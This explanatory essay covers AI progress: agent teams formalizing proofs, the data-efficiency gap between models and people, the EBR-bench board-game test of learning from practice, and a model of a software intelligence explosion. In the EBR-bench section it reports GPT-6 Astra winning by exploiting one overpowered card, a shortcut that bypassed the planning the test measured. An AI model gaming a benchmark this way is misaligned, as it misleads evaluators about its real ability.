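Two projects in 2026 suited parallel work unusually well. Both turned a known mathematical proof into a formal one, written so precisely that a program can check every step. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher produced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no two positive whole numbers raised to the same power above two add up to a third raised to that power. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes a similar effort on the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite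 symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents, directed by company staff, formalized it in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

If 50 agents worked on the classification, they put in 1,200 agent-days and each got through 12.5 pages a day. A single agent at that pace would have needed more than three years. The work divides well because once the team has fixed the exact statement of an intermediate result, one agent can prove it while another uses it. The checking program rejects faulty pieces, so nobody has to read everyone else's work.

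However, mathematicians had already found both proofs, and the agents could work from a known structure. Someone searching for a new proof often doesn't know which intermediate results they need until earlier attempts have failed. More of that work has to happen in sequence, so it probably benefits less from extra agents and more from faster or better ones.

Training has sequential steps too. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens on long software tasks. One such attempt takes 1.7 hours at 161 tokens a second and almost nine hours at 32, and reinforcement learning can't use the result until the attempt ends. A developer with more chips can run more attempts at once and learn from short ones while the long ones continue. But if each round of training has to build on the last, the speed of a single attempt limits how many rounds fit into a month.

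## Data efficiency: how much a model must see to learn

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that AI models learn far less than people do from each example. He contrasts a mathematics student, who might try a textbook exercise once or twice, with reinforcement learning, which can put a model through hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem. He doubts that models' data efficiency has improved much in recent years. He thinks models have become better mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and used computation to produce it.

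If he is right, data efficiency could limit capability, and cheaper chips would not ease that limit. A model might be unable to learn a skill that has few recorded examples, however much computation its developer bought.

### How large the gap is

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to roughly 210 million words by the age of 18, which he rounds to 200 million. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the gap close to a million-fold. A million-fold gap requires 200 trillion tokens, which is near the top of his range. With 10 trillion tokens, the gap is 50,000-fold.

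An earlier estimate, in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023), gives similar numbers for people. A child hears up to a million words a month, though children in homes with little speech may hear only a tenth as much. Keen readers take in about 10 million more words a year.

| Learner | Words or tokens | Compared with Patel's 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Person of 20, little speech and no reading (Frank) | 30 million | 0.15× |
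| Person of 20, much speech and reading (Frank) | 400 million | 2× |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion | 2,500× |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1 trillion | 5,000× |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | 74,000× |

A token is a little shorter than a word, but that hardly matters next to factors of thousands.

Between GPT-3 and DeepSeek V3, the gap between how much language models and humans learn from grew about thirtyfold, while models became much more capable. A forecaster who used the gap to measure how far AI had to go would have wrongly concluded that AI was falling further behind. The growth doesn't mean that newer models learn less from each token, because they also know far more. Frank wrote that models trained on human amounts of language produce incoherent text at best and can't learn a new task from a prompt as larger ones do.

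Patel cites the market for expert work as evidence that data drives progress. Developers pay lawyers, consultants and specialists in formatting Word documents to write example answers and marking schemes. By his account, each skill takes at least hundreds of such experts, and the companies that supply them earn billions of dollars a year. He also points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that rivals can copy data, but not the developer's training tricks, by questioning a public model.

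The short lag is weaker evidence than the spending, because tricks also spread between companies when they publish their methods, as DeepSeek did, or when researchers change employers. Experiments that separate the effects of newer text and newer training recipes do support Patel's view, at least for small models.

### Would a larger model need less data?

Larger models learn more from the same text, and the brain is larger than any current model if each synapse counts as one parameter. Patel compares about 100 trillion synapses with roughly 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. But he argues that even unlimited size would cut the data needed by a factor of only about 10. His claim rests on a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, usually called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

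L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues modelled loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. The loss, L, measures how badly the model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are fitted constants. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. They found α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

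Take a compute-optimal model, meaning one whose developer divided a fixed amount of computation between size and data in the way that gives the lowest loss. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so a model 1% larger has to make do with about 1% less data. At the best division, that change lowers the second term by exactly as much as it raises the third:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α, or 0.82, times the data term, and the two add up to 1.82 × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term. If it learns from D′ tokens, it reaches the same loss when

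B/D′^β = 1.82 × B/D^β

Solving for the ratio gives D/D′ = 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. A and B cancel, so the saving is the same for compute-optimal models of every size. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which reduces the saving to a factor of about 7. Patel's figure of 10 is therefore slightly too high.

The result depends on the starting point, however. Developers often train a model on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, usually put at about 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Some use 2,000 tokens per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens, the size term is much larger than the data term, so an infinitely large model could match it with far less data. It would need 58 times less under the original constants, or about 175 times less under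 the refitted ones. That is still 90 to 280 billion tokens, at least 450 times what Patel's adult has heard.

The formula also assumes that a larger model never does worse on the same data, that every token is new, and that the curve continues far beyond the sizes anyone has tested. Most importantly, it describes only one way of learning, so it can't rule out another that gets more from each example. Patel thinks the brain uses such a method, since people seem to him to be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

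Loss is also hard to use for comparing models with people. Even early language models predict the next token better than people do, so nobody can place a person on the curve by their loss. A small drop in loss might also bring a large improvement in something else, such as how quickly a model learns a new task. The calculation is good evidence that size alone won't let models reach today's loss on the amount of text a person sees, but weaker evidence about how much text a very large model would need to be useful.

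### Is the comparison fair?

Patel's comparison has drawn several objections that it leaves out most of what people learn from. One is that evolution had already trained the brain for hundreds of millions of years before a child starts learning. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied the settings and goals of the learning process, and that each brain still has to learn for itself.

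People don't inherit a finished model, but even a few inherited assumptions can save a great deal of data. Knowing that objects continue to exist when out of sight, for example, would spare a learner from considering many wrong explanations. A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues shows how much people rely on such assumptions. They disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognize a ladder or a key by its appearance. The time to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty, and players moved almost at random. The experiment doesn't separate inborn assumptions from those the players learned as children.

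Another objection is that children also see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through all the senses by adulthood, still well short of a frontier model's text. Measured in bits, however, a child's visual input alone exceeds that text. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or 2 × 10¹⁵ bits over 200 million waking seconds, roughly the first 12 years of life. A collection of 40 trillion tokens, with about 4 bits of information each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, about a twelfth as many.

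The two counts differ because much of what the eye sends is repetitive, and nobody knows how much of it the brain learns from. Patel's better argument is that blind people are just as intelligent as sighted people, although vision makes up nearly all sensory data by volume. Deaf people who sign and read also take in fewer words than his 200 million. Abundant sensory data may help with particular skills, such as catching a ball, but general intelligence evidently doesn't depend on it.

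Frank suggested that the social character of children's language might matter too, since adults simplify their speech and respond to what the child says. The BabyLM challenge lets researchers test parts of this idea. Entrants train language models on 10 million or 100 million words, amounts that a child might hear. Many tried ordering the text from easy to hard, but this helped little. Because the text is fixed, the challenge can't test what a child gains by asking a question and getting an answer.

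The most serious objection is that the comparison starts counting too late for humans. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The fair counterpart is a trained model learning something new, not an untrained one. By that standard, models often look quick. A frontier model can usually start using an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example, or unfamiliar software after reading its documentation. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the human standard in ARC Prize's games.

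Patel answers that the gap persists after the initial training. Developers still hire many experts to teach a model each new skill, whereas an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers. Steven Byrnes similarly argues that if people's years of prior experience explained the gap, a company could let a general learning program watch videos and explore virtual worlds for the equivalent of 18 years, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. That would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done, so he infers that nobody knows how to do it.

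These replies leave a gap that is smaller than the million-fold one and harder to measure. Trained models can follow new instructions after very few examples, but they still usually need far more material than a person does to become expert at a new skill. People draw quite different conclusions from the gap about when human-level AI will arrive, and its size can't settle which is right. Byrnes expects someone to find a much better learning method, and guesses that human-level AI could then be trained on a single gaming GPU, though he bases this mainly on his view of how the brain computes. Others think human-level AI must be far off because nobody has found such a method.

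### Buying data efficiency with computation

Until recently, developers had little reason to economize on text, because more was usually available. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the computation spent on initial training quadruples. At those rates, over five years text would increase by 16% and computation by a factor of about 1,000.

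The easiest response is to use the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023 with models of up to 9 billion parameters. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes their work as showing that up to four passes through the data are almost as good as new text, but that the benefit of further passes falls quickly. A developer with 10 trillion good tokens can therefore train as if it had nearly 40 trillion.

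Kim and colleagues asked how far a developer could get with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's figure for a person's first 18 years. With standard methods, adding more passes over the text or more parameters eventually made the models worse, because they memorized the text instead of learning general patterns. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. This contradicts the Chinchilla law's assumption that greater size always helps. It also contradicts the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, who had left out most of the runs in which this happened.

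Two changes helped. One was to strengthen weight decay, a pressure during training that keeps the parameters small, to 30 times its usual level. The other was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Kim and colleagues then extended their curves to infinitely large models and infinitely many of them:

| Method | Lowest loss on 200 million tokens | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|
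| Standard training, best settings | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.3× |
| The same, averaging unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.2× |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best system actually built, which averaged five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. One small model trained on text generated by eight averaged models kept 83% of the benefit, so a user need not run all eight.

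Kim and colleagues report a 17.5-fold saving in data on mathematical text. Eight averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on a group of mathematics tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens in the collection scored 39.2%. But the single model used the original settings for that collection, and smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. With equally careful tuning, the model with more data would probably have scored higher, making the saving smaller.

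Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, pushed the same idea further with only 100 million tokens. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model in short cycles and saved a copy after each. Each later copy learned partly from the predictions of the one before it, and the final predictions came from a weighted average of the saved copies. After 256 passes through the text, this method did about as well as standard training would with 12 times as much data. After 960 passes, the figure was 12.9 times.

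At the end, nearly four times the computation therefore brought very little improvement. The 960 passes add up to 96 billion tokens read, 74 times as many as one pass through the 1.29 billion tokens they replaced. The resulting system correctly answered 49% of the questions on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions (unrelated to ARC-AGI) on which guessing gets about 25%. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a child hears 100 million words before the age of nine.

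It is uncertain whether such savings continue at the scale of frontier models. Kim and colleagues found similar gains from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and their curves suggest that the gains would persist beyond that. But *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that, in models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, extra computation becomes a worse substitute for new data as the model and the amount of data grow. That paper tested repetition and paraphrasing, not averaged models, so both results can be true.

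Larger experiments suggest that machine-written text can partly substitute for more original text. In 2025 Yang and colleagues paired related documents, trained a model to write one of each pair from the other, and used it to produce new documents on the same subjects. For models of 3 and 6 billion parameters trained on up to a trillion tokens, the new documents gave up to about 60% of the improvement from 20 times as much original text.

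Game-playing programs can also use more computation to learn from less experience. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program, learns to predict how a game will respond and uses those predictions to plan its moves. After the equivalent of two hours' play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human reference score on 15. It failed badly at games that reward patient exploration, such as Private Eye, where it scored about 100 and people scored about 70,000.

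Byrnes objects to leaving such practice out of comparisons between programs and the brain, since a person who replays a chess game in their head stops taking in new information to do so. That objection doesn't matter to a developer with plenty of chips and little data. But the measured savings are mostly between 2-fold and 20-fold, while the gap in language data between models and people is at least several thousandfold. Known methods can make scarce data go further, but they don't yet approach human efficiency.

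### Learning a board game by practice

The experiments on text measure how much data a model needs for its initial training. For someone who wants an AI system to learn a job, it matters more whether a trained model improves with practice. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test this. It uses part of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it. The player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the tested part once.

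In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at first learned almost nothing from repeated play. Their scores stayed roughly level over 30 playthroughs, far below an expert player's 20 objectives. The models could take notes between games but repeated their mistakes. Careless play leads to "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and shortens the day. An expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue a round, a player moving at random took 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. The models also tried few of the possible decks. Even a guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

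That result lasted only a few months. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's author page for one of the benchmark's researchers. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it let players skip most of the planning the test was meant to measure.

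Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now separates learning from initial skill by comparing two runs of the same model. In one run, the model plays ten games, and the better of its last two counts. In the other, it plays only two games and has to score as well as it can from the start. The learning score is the first result minus the second. In late July, learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the longer run in one setting, and other frontier models gained 2 to 3.

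Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that the newest models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Since GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median person on average, and they occasionally match the best.

The human results are less certain. They come from 13 people whom Epoch AI's researchers found through their own contacts. People can't start again as beginners, so each person's learning score is the difference between their scores in the first two games and the last two. The participants knew that the first games didn't count, which may have lowered those scores and made their learning look larger. But an outside audit concluded that the setup probably understates the models' ability to learn. When a model's record of the game gets too long, the system compresses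 it, and the model has to rely on its notes for the details.

People and models get the same number of games in this test, so it avoids most of the disputes about sensory data and evolution. The models have already been trained on trillions of tokens, but they can now also improve at something unfamiliar within ten attempts. That weakens Patel's claim that models still need enormous amounts of material for each additional skill. However, the learning consists of notes for one game with fixed rules and a clear score, and a model without its notes would have to start again. A job where mistakes take months to show up would be a much harder test.

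### Where the gap matters

Poor data efficiency matters least when a computer can produce the data. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that a program called Ataraxos beat a four-time world champion at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, by 15 games to 1 with 4 draws. It had learned from 163 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. Ataraxos needed nearly 900 times as much practice, but each game took little computation. Programming and formal mathematics are similar, because models can practise on as many checkable problems as developers can generate.

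The gap is also easy to tolerate when many users share one trained model. If 300 experts each spend 200 hours teaching a skill at $100 an hour, the lessons cost $6 million. That is far too much to train one employee, but spread over a billion uses it is 0.6 cents a use. Patel accepts this argument, writing that a person who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming a competent developer would never be worth training, but a model that does so can then work for everyone at once. He therefore expects AI companies to earn a great deal from common office tasks without ever matching human data efficiency.

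Rare skills are different. If only 50 people in the world can repair a certain kind of instrument, no company can hire 300 of them, and too few customers would use the result to repay the cost. The same applies to knowledge that exists only inside one firm, such as which of its suppliers deliver late. The firm can put such facts in a prompt, but the judgment an employee builds up over years is harder to write down. In these cases, a model that learns from practice as people do would gain abilities that more computation can't easily provide.

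In robotics, examples are scarce because someone has to record them in the physical world. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, so the machinery is evidently good enough for useful work. Yet millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't produced robots that can handle complex, open-ended tasks. Better simulators may help, but they have to reproduce friction, soft materials and human behaviour well enough for skills learned in simulation to work on real robots.

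Driving shows that a company can sometimes overcome the gap by collecting data on a huge scale. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its software by mid-2026, which at 30 miles an hour is more than 300 million hours, or about 3,600 times as much, though only part of that will have been useful for training. Some of the difference may come from the model's small size, because it has to fit in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, so its model has thousands of times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. By the Chinchilla law, a smaller model needs more data to reach the same loss, so a larger computer in the car would reduce the amount of data needed. Few other physical jobs have millions of customers who collect data while they work.

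New research fields combine several of these difficulties. There are no worked examples of a discovery that hasn't been made yet, and a laboratory may get only a few results a month. A scientist who can learn from ten experiments then has an advantage over a model that needs ten thousand. But much of the reasoning may carry over from older fields, and in mathematics or computer science a model can test many ideas cheaply. Data efficiency is therefore most likely to limit AI research where each trial is slow or expensive, such as work on very large training runs. Patel expects AI companies to try to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn.

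## Automated AI research: why efficiency and capability may both be needed

AI companies hope that AI systems will soon do much of their research, including the search for cheaper ways to train and run models. Better AI would then help produce even better AI. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating even if the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI has been improving fast enough for that to happen.

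A model by Tadepalli, of the AI governance organization GovAI, separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research output per unit of inference computation on those tasks.

### One number for software progress

Earlier models used a single measure. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumed that AI had already automated all AI research. Better software then increases the number of researchers, because if each AI researcher needs half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last.

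The measure r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose one doubling of total research takes a year, and the next takes twice as much work. If r is 2, efficiency has doubled twice and the AI workforce has quadrupled, so the next doubling takes only six months. If r is 1, every doubling takes a year. If r is 0.5, the workforce has grown only 1.4-fold, and the next doubling takes about 17 months. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4. Central estimates in other studies range from 0.83, for chess programs, to 1.89, for language models.

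Tadepalli objects to a single measure because it implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. By that measure, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

### Why neither kind of progress is enough

In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that complement each other, so excellent code can't fully make up for a badly chosen experiment. Let L be the number of human researchers and α the share of tasks that AI can do. X is the amount of work the chips can supply, counted in researcher-equivalents. It equals the physical stock of chips times their efficiency at research tasks. A further number, σ, between 0 and 1, describes how easily extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Research capacity is then

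R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as α is no larger than X/(L + X). Beyond that point the chips' work is spread so thin that people have to help with the automated tasks, and R is simply L + X.

With σ at 0.5 the formula becomes R = 1 / (α²/X + (1−α)²/L), which is easy to work by hand. A company with 100 human researchers and no AI has a research capacity of 100. With AI, its capacity depends on both kinds of progress:

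| Work the chips can supply | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 researcher-equivalents | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 researcher-equivalents | 364 | 1,099 |
| 10,000 researcher-equivalents | 396 | 5,525 |

If AI can do only half of the research tasks, a hundredfold gain in efficiency less than doubles the company's research. The same 100 people still have to do the other half, so however fast the AI gets, research capacity can't exceed that of 400 people working without AI. In general, the ceiling is L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), where L is the number of people, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

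In the first row, extending AI to 90% of the tasks without making it more efficient adds nothing, because the chips still supply the work of only 100 researchers. Only the two improvements together produce a large gain.

### The conditions for an explosion

Let A be the level of AI technology. Its growth rate in the model is

g_A = δ × R^λ / A^β

where δ is a constant, β reflects how much harder ideas get to find, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. As A rises, efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ).

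If the chips are the tighter limit, research capacity grows like A^η, so the growth rate changes like A^(λη−β). If the human-only tasks are the tighter limit, capacity grows like A^(μ/(1−σ)), so the growth rate changes like A^(λμ/(1−σ)−β). The smaller exponent wins in the end. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both exponents are positive, which means that both of these ratios exceed 1:

- efficiency returns: r_E = λη/β
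- capability returns: r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

Nobody can measure A directly, because technology has no natural unit. Tadepalli gets round this by looking at a period of roughly steady growth. For g_A to stay constant, R^λ must grow as fast as A^β. Substituting that condition turns both ratios into rates that researchers can estimate:

- r_E = g_ν / g_R
- r_C = k × s × g_h / ((1−σ) × g_R)

The growth rates are in logarithmic units, so a rate of g multiplies a quantity by e^g each year.

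| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| g_ν, growth of efficiency at fixed tasks | 0.92 (2.5× a year) | 0.42–2.02 |
| g_R, growth of research staff | 0.86 (2.4× a year) | 0.64–1.15 |
| g_h, growth of the time horizon | 1.93 (6.9× a year) | 1.57–2.36 |
| s, share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| k, how quickly long tasks thin out | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| σ, substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

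Efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four published rates. Half the weight goes to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of how fast better algorithms cut the cost of running open models on GPQA Diamond, and the rest to three estimates based on training. The 0.86 comes from the growth of staff at leading AI companies since late 2022.

Capability returns take more steps to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. METR (2026) updated its task suite and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The horizon of the leading models doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 on. Tadepalli uses the faster trend.

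Part of that growth came from larger training runs, which can't be assumed in an explosion with a fixed stock of chips. Training computation grew 4.5-fold a year, or 1.50 in logarithmic units, while algorithms improved at an estimated rate of 1.27 in the same units. Software therefore accounts for 1.27/(1.27 + 1.50), or 46%, of the growth.

To turn a time horizon into a share of research, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The share then depends on how many working hours go into long tasks. Above four hours, Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). With k at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do 60% of the work that previously only people could do.

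Combining these numbers gives 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86), or about 3.45 using unrounded inputs. Each doubling of total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks about 11-fold. Both conditions hold, but the efficiency condition is only barely met.

Returns of 1.07 would also produce a very gradual explosion. Once efficiency determines the pace of research, each doubling of research takes about 5% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the tenth would still take nearly eight months.

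### What the 49% means

The inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from their ranges. Capability and efficiency returns both exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Only capability returns exceeded 1 in 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws.

The 49% describes how often the condition holds within ranges chosen to span the published evidence, most of which concerns past AI development. Tadepalli writes that it is not the probability of an explosion. Different ranges would give a different percentage, and a probability would also have to account for the chance that the model is wrong.

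Of the six inputs, the rate of efficiency progress matters most to whether a draw ends in an explosion. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome, while learning the other five together would remove 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

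The four rates behind the 0.92 show why. Used alone, the rate estimated from the cost of running models gives efficiency returns of 1.36. Ho and colleagues' trend for language models gives 1.15, and a similar trend for image classifiers gives 1.07. The fourth rate, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of training, gives 0.10.

The growth rate of research staff may be even less certain than its range suggests. Research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by about 23% a year, and using that rate would raise the estimate of efficiency returns to 4.4. Tadepalli has reason to use staff figures from the leading companies, since they train the models in question, but those companies also use methods that outsiders publish. The data also cover different periods, with three of the four efficiency trends starting in 2012 and the staff figures in late 2022.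 Ho and Whitfill argue that the whole debate rests on less reliable data than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve the data.

This uncertainty weakens Tadepalli's advice to policymakers. In the model, a regulator could rule out an explosion by holding efficiency returns at or below 1. At the baseline, that means lowering them by only about 6%. But the 95% interval for those returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a regulator couldn't tell whether a 6% reduction was unnecessary or far too small.

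Adding capability to the model also changed the result little. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of draws, so a test based on efficiency alone would have given nearly the same answer as the full test. Eth and Davidson's approach and Tadepalli's differ most if AI remains unable to do some essential part of research. If AI can do all of it, humans are no longer a bottleneck and efficiency is again the only condition.

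### Quality, cost and long tasks

Tadepalli rejects the idea that many weak researchers can replace a strong one, but accepts that cheaper work can substitute for better work within a single task. In the model, a program that writes excellent code can have the same efficiency as one that writes adequate code at a fraction of the cost.

That is reasonable for tasks such as fixing bugs, where low prices allow many mediocre attempts and a test can pick out one that works. It is doubtful for choosing a research direction, because a thousand ordinary suggestions may not include the good one, and somebody still has to recognize it. In the model, AI with better judgment than any human researcher would count only as more efficient at that task, and a price trend for exam answers wouldn't show the difference. Tadepalli concedes that the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman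 research judgment, which is central to *AI 2027*.

The assumption about long tasks is based on very few of them. Tadepalli estimated k from 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing, but only 15 took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Lowering the threshold from four hours to one reduces k from 1.31 to 0.52. Many research projects last months, and the data don't show how the hours in those projects are distributed.

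Even so, a single unfavorable input doesn't overturn the capability result. Capability returns are still about 1.4 if k is 0.52, or if σ is zero, which means that output on one task can't make up at all for a shortage on another. The two changes together lower them to about 0.5.

A bigger problem is that the model implies a lot of automation already. Only 12% of the work on the fitted curve is beyond an AI with a 16-hour time horizon, which the best models have roughly reached. But the curve describes METR's test tasks, which are scored automatically and need little outside context. METR rates its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task has about three. AI also does worse where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the tasks METR chose to test judgment. If AI research contains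 many such tasks, task length is a poor guide to which ones AI can do, and capability could be the bottleneck after all.

### Computation for experiments

The model includes only the computation that runs AI researchers. In practice, those researchers would also need chips to train models and test ideas. In an explosion with a fixed stock of chips, the more chips a company used to run researchers, the fewer it would have for their experiments.

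How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can manage with fewer or smaller experiments. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu estimated how well research staff and computation substitute for each other. When they counted all research computation, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that companies could replace one with the other fairly easily. When they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models, it was about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra chips. The two results support opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion, and they differ only because of how computation is defined. Tadepalli calls experimental computation one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and leaves it to future work.

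### Would data run out?

A shortage of data might also limit an intelligence explosion, because today's models learn from far more data than people do. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage would slow an explosion but not stop it. An explosion would consist of getting the same abilities from less computation and less data. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments, so faster research doesn't require a matching increase in data.

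Forethought takes two other shortages more seriously. One is a shortage of high-quality data. Developers now improve their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts for demonstrations, but these methods can only make the data as good as the best people can make it. To improve it further, AI would have to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks this is possible, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it, but expects it to take more time and computation.

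The other shortage would be of training data about anything new that AI invents. Current models can work with the transformer because their training data includes millions of explanations, discussions and programs that use it. A new design would have no such literature, so AI might match human researchers on existing methods but do worse than them on its own inventions. AI could write the missing material itself, and Forethought calls the extra effort this would take a "paradigm tax".

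On this argument, each handicap slows every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. In Tadepalli's equation, a constant handicap lowers δ, which slows progress but doesn't change either of the two returns. Forethought would be surprised if such handicaps made an explosion take more than twice as long.

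The conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same size. If good data gets steadily harder to make as AI improves, the effect resembles an increase in β. With efficiency returns at 1.07, a 7% increase is enough to end the acceleration. Forethought also accepts that data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from, but few records of how good researchers decide what to try.

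The strongest objection to an explosion appears as an aside in Forethought's own article. Past gains in training methods depended partly on growing training runs, so algorithms might have improved only half as fast if training computation had stayed constant. In that case, r would be half as large. Forethought writes that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion", but classes it as a shortage of computation, not data.

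Halving Tadepalli's efficiency returns would reduce them to about 0.5, and each doubling of research would then take nearly 40% longer than the last. The baseline already partly allows for this, because one of its estimates counts only improvements independent of scale, but that estimate has just a sixth of the weight. The fall in the cost of running models also comes partly from extra training. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold cut in running costs takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. With the stock of chips fixed, such cuts would soon become hard to repeat.

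### How much of AI research is automated

Companies report that they use AI heavily but still depend on people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. OpenAI believes it now has a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting up to a few days under human direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

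But very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. People also had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than ever before, though its computing power had also grown.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. This weakness matters because better inference software is one way to raise efficiency in Tadepalli's sense.

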